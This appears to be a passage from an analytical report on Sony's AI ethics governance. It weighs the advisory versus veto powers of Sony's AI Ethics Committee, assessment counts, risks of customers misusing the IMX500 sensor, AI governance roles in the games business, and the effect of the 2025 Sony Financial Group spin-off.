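Nikkei made the strongest claim about the Committee's power, reporting in December 2020 that it "will have the power to halt development on products with issues". According to the report, Sony could drop even products well into development and recall those it had already sold. Nikkei Asia's version of the story also said that Sony would improve or drop unsuitable products, but it described the Committee's role only as examining how well products complied with the Guidelines. It also reported that the CEO appoints all the members, whereas Sony's own chart shows the chair appointing all the other members.

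Sony later described the Committee's powers more modestly. In September 2021, it told the ministry that the Committee recommends ways to deal with risks and in some cases issues a *chūshi kankoku*, a formal recommendation to stop. In its 2023 slides, the AI Ethics Office mentions only recommendations and support.

Nikkei may have shortened "recommend stopping" to "halt", or Sony may have planned a veto and dropped the idea before the assessments began. Sony's accounts deserve more weight because they came after the process started, and because a company has little reason to understate its ethics committee's power to a ministry. On this evidence, the Committee advises and others make the final decision.

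Sony has not published a procedure for disagreements between the Committee and a business unit. A unit that rejected the Committee's advice could apparently go ahead unless someone with more authority stepped in. The chair could take the dispute to the CEO, who can stop the product. The quality department could also block the sale if its checklist required the unit to resolve the Committee's concerns, but Sony has not disclosed whether the checklist requires this. An employee who thought a manager had ignored a serious warning could use the group's ethics hotline, which accepts reports of possible breaches of internal policies.

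Sony has made clear that some of its other checks are binding. According to its 2021 sustainability report, Sony checks its business partners to comply with sanctions, trade controls and money-laundering laws, and the results determine whether a transaction can proceed and whether it needs extra safeguards. Sony could adopt a similar rule for AI products with serious unresolved risks. It would then need to decide who could overrule the Committee, since a mistaken veto could waste years of a business's work.

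No public source appears to name a product that Sony stopped, recalled or changed on the Committee's advice. This is weak evidence that the Committee has never objected to a product, because companies rarely announce products they cancel during development. But Sony's statement to the ministry describes what the Committee may do, not whether it has ever recommended cancelling a product.

### How many products has Sony assessed?

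According to the AI Ethics Office's timeline, Sony adopted a policy in 2019 of assessing all its AI-related products. It was still developing the assessment framework in the fiscal year to March 2021, and made assessments mandatory for electronics in July 2021. The timeline's entry for 2022 reports at least 100 assessments.

Sony does not say whether that figure covers 2022 alone or everything since the start. The first reading gives an average of at least eight assessments a month, and the second between five and six. Either rate suggests a regular process. But Sony has not published the number of AI products it was developing, so the figure cannot show whether Sony met its goal of assessing all of them.

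The intended scope is also slightly unclear. Sony AI wrote in 2021 that Sony would screen all its AI products, but the following month Fortune, paraphrasing Xiang, reported that the assessments would cover "certain" AI-powered products. Xiang may have meant that only some products need a detailed review, which would make sense for a small team.

No later total appears to be public. Sony's entry in JEITA's February 2026 survey describes the Guidelines but includes no assessment figures.

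Sony has released more detail about its checks on suppliers than about its checks on AI products. Kambe reported that over three years Sony had assessed 819 supplier factories, asked 100 of them to make improvements and visited 29. His article gives no similar figures for AI. Sony could publish how many AI products passed, needed changes or received advice to stop without identifying the products.

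### Electronics and image sensors

Electronics was a practical place to start because its products already had to go through the quality system. The assessment rules probably cover image sensors too. The sensor business reports its results separately, but Fujita's overview divided the group into entertainment, electronics and finance, and of those three, sensors belong with electronics.

The IMX500 is an image sensor with built-in AI. Sony listed its commercial launch among the achievements of the fiscal year to March 2021, so it went on sale before assessments became mandatory. But Fujita's office used the sensor as a pilot case while developing an assessment process with Microsoft.

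A sensor is harder to assess than a finished camera because customers decide how to use it. Sony and Microsoft set up a joint laboratory where other companies helped develop AI for the IMX500. Sony's parking trial in Rome, run with partner companies, also aimed to improve public transport and pedestrian safety. Another customer might use similar equipment to follow particular people or monitor a protest. Sony's assessors can check how secure the sensor is and what data it sends, but they cannot foresee every use.

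In its 2020 human rights assessment, BSR warned Sony about abuses by customers, including customers Sony deals with only indirectly. Sony replied in general terms that it would monitor the risks it had identified and take the necessary measures. It has not said whether the Committee reviews customers' plans for the IMX500 or whether sales contracts prohibit any uses. Without such reviews or prohibitions, the Committee could approve a safe sensor that a customer then uses harmfully.

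IBM's Japanese subsidiary told the ministry that it had decided, and publicly announced, not to use facial recognition in public places because of the risk of racial discrimination. Sony could set a similar limit for its sensors. Customers would know the rule before they designed a system, and the Committee would have a firmer standard than whether society accepts a product's purpose. But a strict limit could rule out useful applications, such as finding a missing child, so Sony would have to define the exceptions carefully.

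### Games, film and music

Fujita planned to extend the assessments from electronics to finance and entertainment. The AI Ethics Office repeated the plan in almost the same words in 2023, which suggests that most of the work had not yet been done. There appears to be no public record of mandatory assessments having since begun in games, music or film.

The electronics process does not transfer easily to entertainment. A film has no mass production stage like a camera's, and a game can change every few weeks after release. The people most affected may also be those who make the work. The Express Tribune's *Sony 2025 report outlines AI plans for anime production* describes an automatic lip-sync engine, introduced in 2021, that uses the sounds and timing of recorded speech to make dubbing faster. Someone assessing this tool would need to examine how it changes the work of animators and voice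 actors, which a test for recognition errors would not measure.

Sony Interactive Entertainment has developed its own arrangements for games. It advertised for a Senior Director, AI Governance, who would create frameworks for assessing risks such as bias and poor security, monitor how the company uses AI, and recommend improvements. The salary range of $279,600 to $419,300 and the requirement for 15 years' experience suggest a job with some influence. However, the advertisement does not explicitly give the director the power to stop a project, or mention any need for the group Committee's approval.

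A second job advertisement, Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Senior Responsible AI & Governance Manager* (2026), is better evidence that reviews actually take place. The manager would run the process for submitting AI projects for review, and assess ethical and safety risks. The company also wanted someone who understood generative AI and could help develop long-term strategies for AI products and tools. It therefore expected to build more of them, though the advertisement does not specify which parts of game development they would serve.

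The March 2026 advertisement offers a chance to "build and mature an AI governance program", so the company's program was evidently unfinished. The advertisement does not mention the Committee. The games business probably reviews AI projects under its own procedures, with advice from the group's ethics staff. These reviews may be as thorough as those in electronics, but they would not prove that Sony extended the Committee's assessments to games.

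Sony has disclosed even less about how its music and film businesses assess AI. The Guidelines and Xiang's group-wide role cover both, but that doesn't mean either business has its own assessors or requires every AI project to pass a review.

### Finance and the 2025 spin-off

One of Fujita's examples is the preliminary screening of mortgage applications. The fairness principle would require checking whether applicants who are equally able to repay get different results, and the transparency principle would require the lender to be able to explain a refusal. Nikkei Asia gave a related example from the United States, where a regulator investigated Goldman Sachs in 2019 over possible sex discrimination in credit card limits.

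The Japanese banking group SMFG told the ministry in 2021 that people make the final decision when it uses AI, so that an unfair output does not reach a customer directly. Its rules also call for caution in areas where the reasons for a decision matter. Human review helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the model. Sony has not published a comparable rule for its mortgage screening or said whether the Committee ever assessed the system.

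In October 2025, Sony partially spun off Sony Financial Group, which holds its finance businesses. Sony distributed most of the shares to its own shareholders and kept a minority stake, so the Guidelines no longer bind the finance company's staff by default. The spin-off appears to have removed the main reason for extending the Committee's work to finance, as Sony had planned, and until then there was no public sign that the extension had begun.

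Sony Financial Group could keep the Guidelines voluntarily, and Sony could make compliance a condition of using its brand. Neither company appears to have announced such an arrangement. Unless one exists, Sony Financial Group is responsible for assessing a mortgage model, and the Committee has no documented right to review it.
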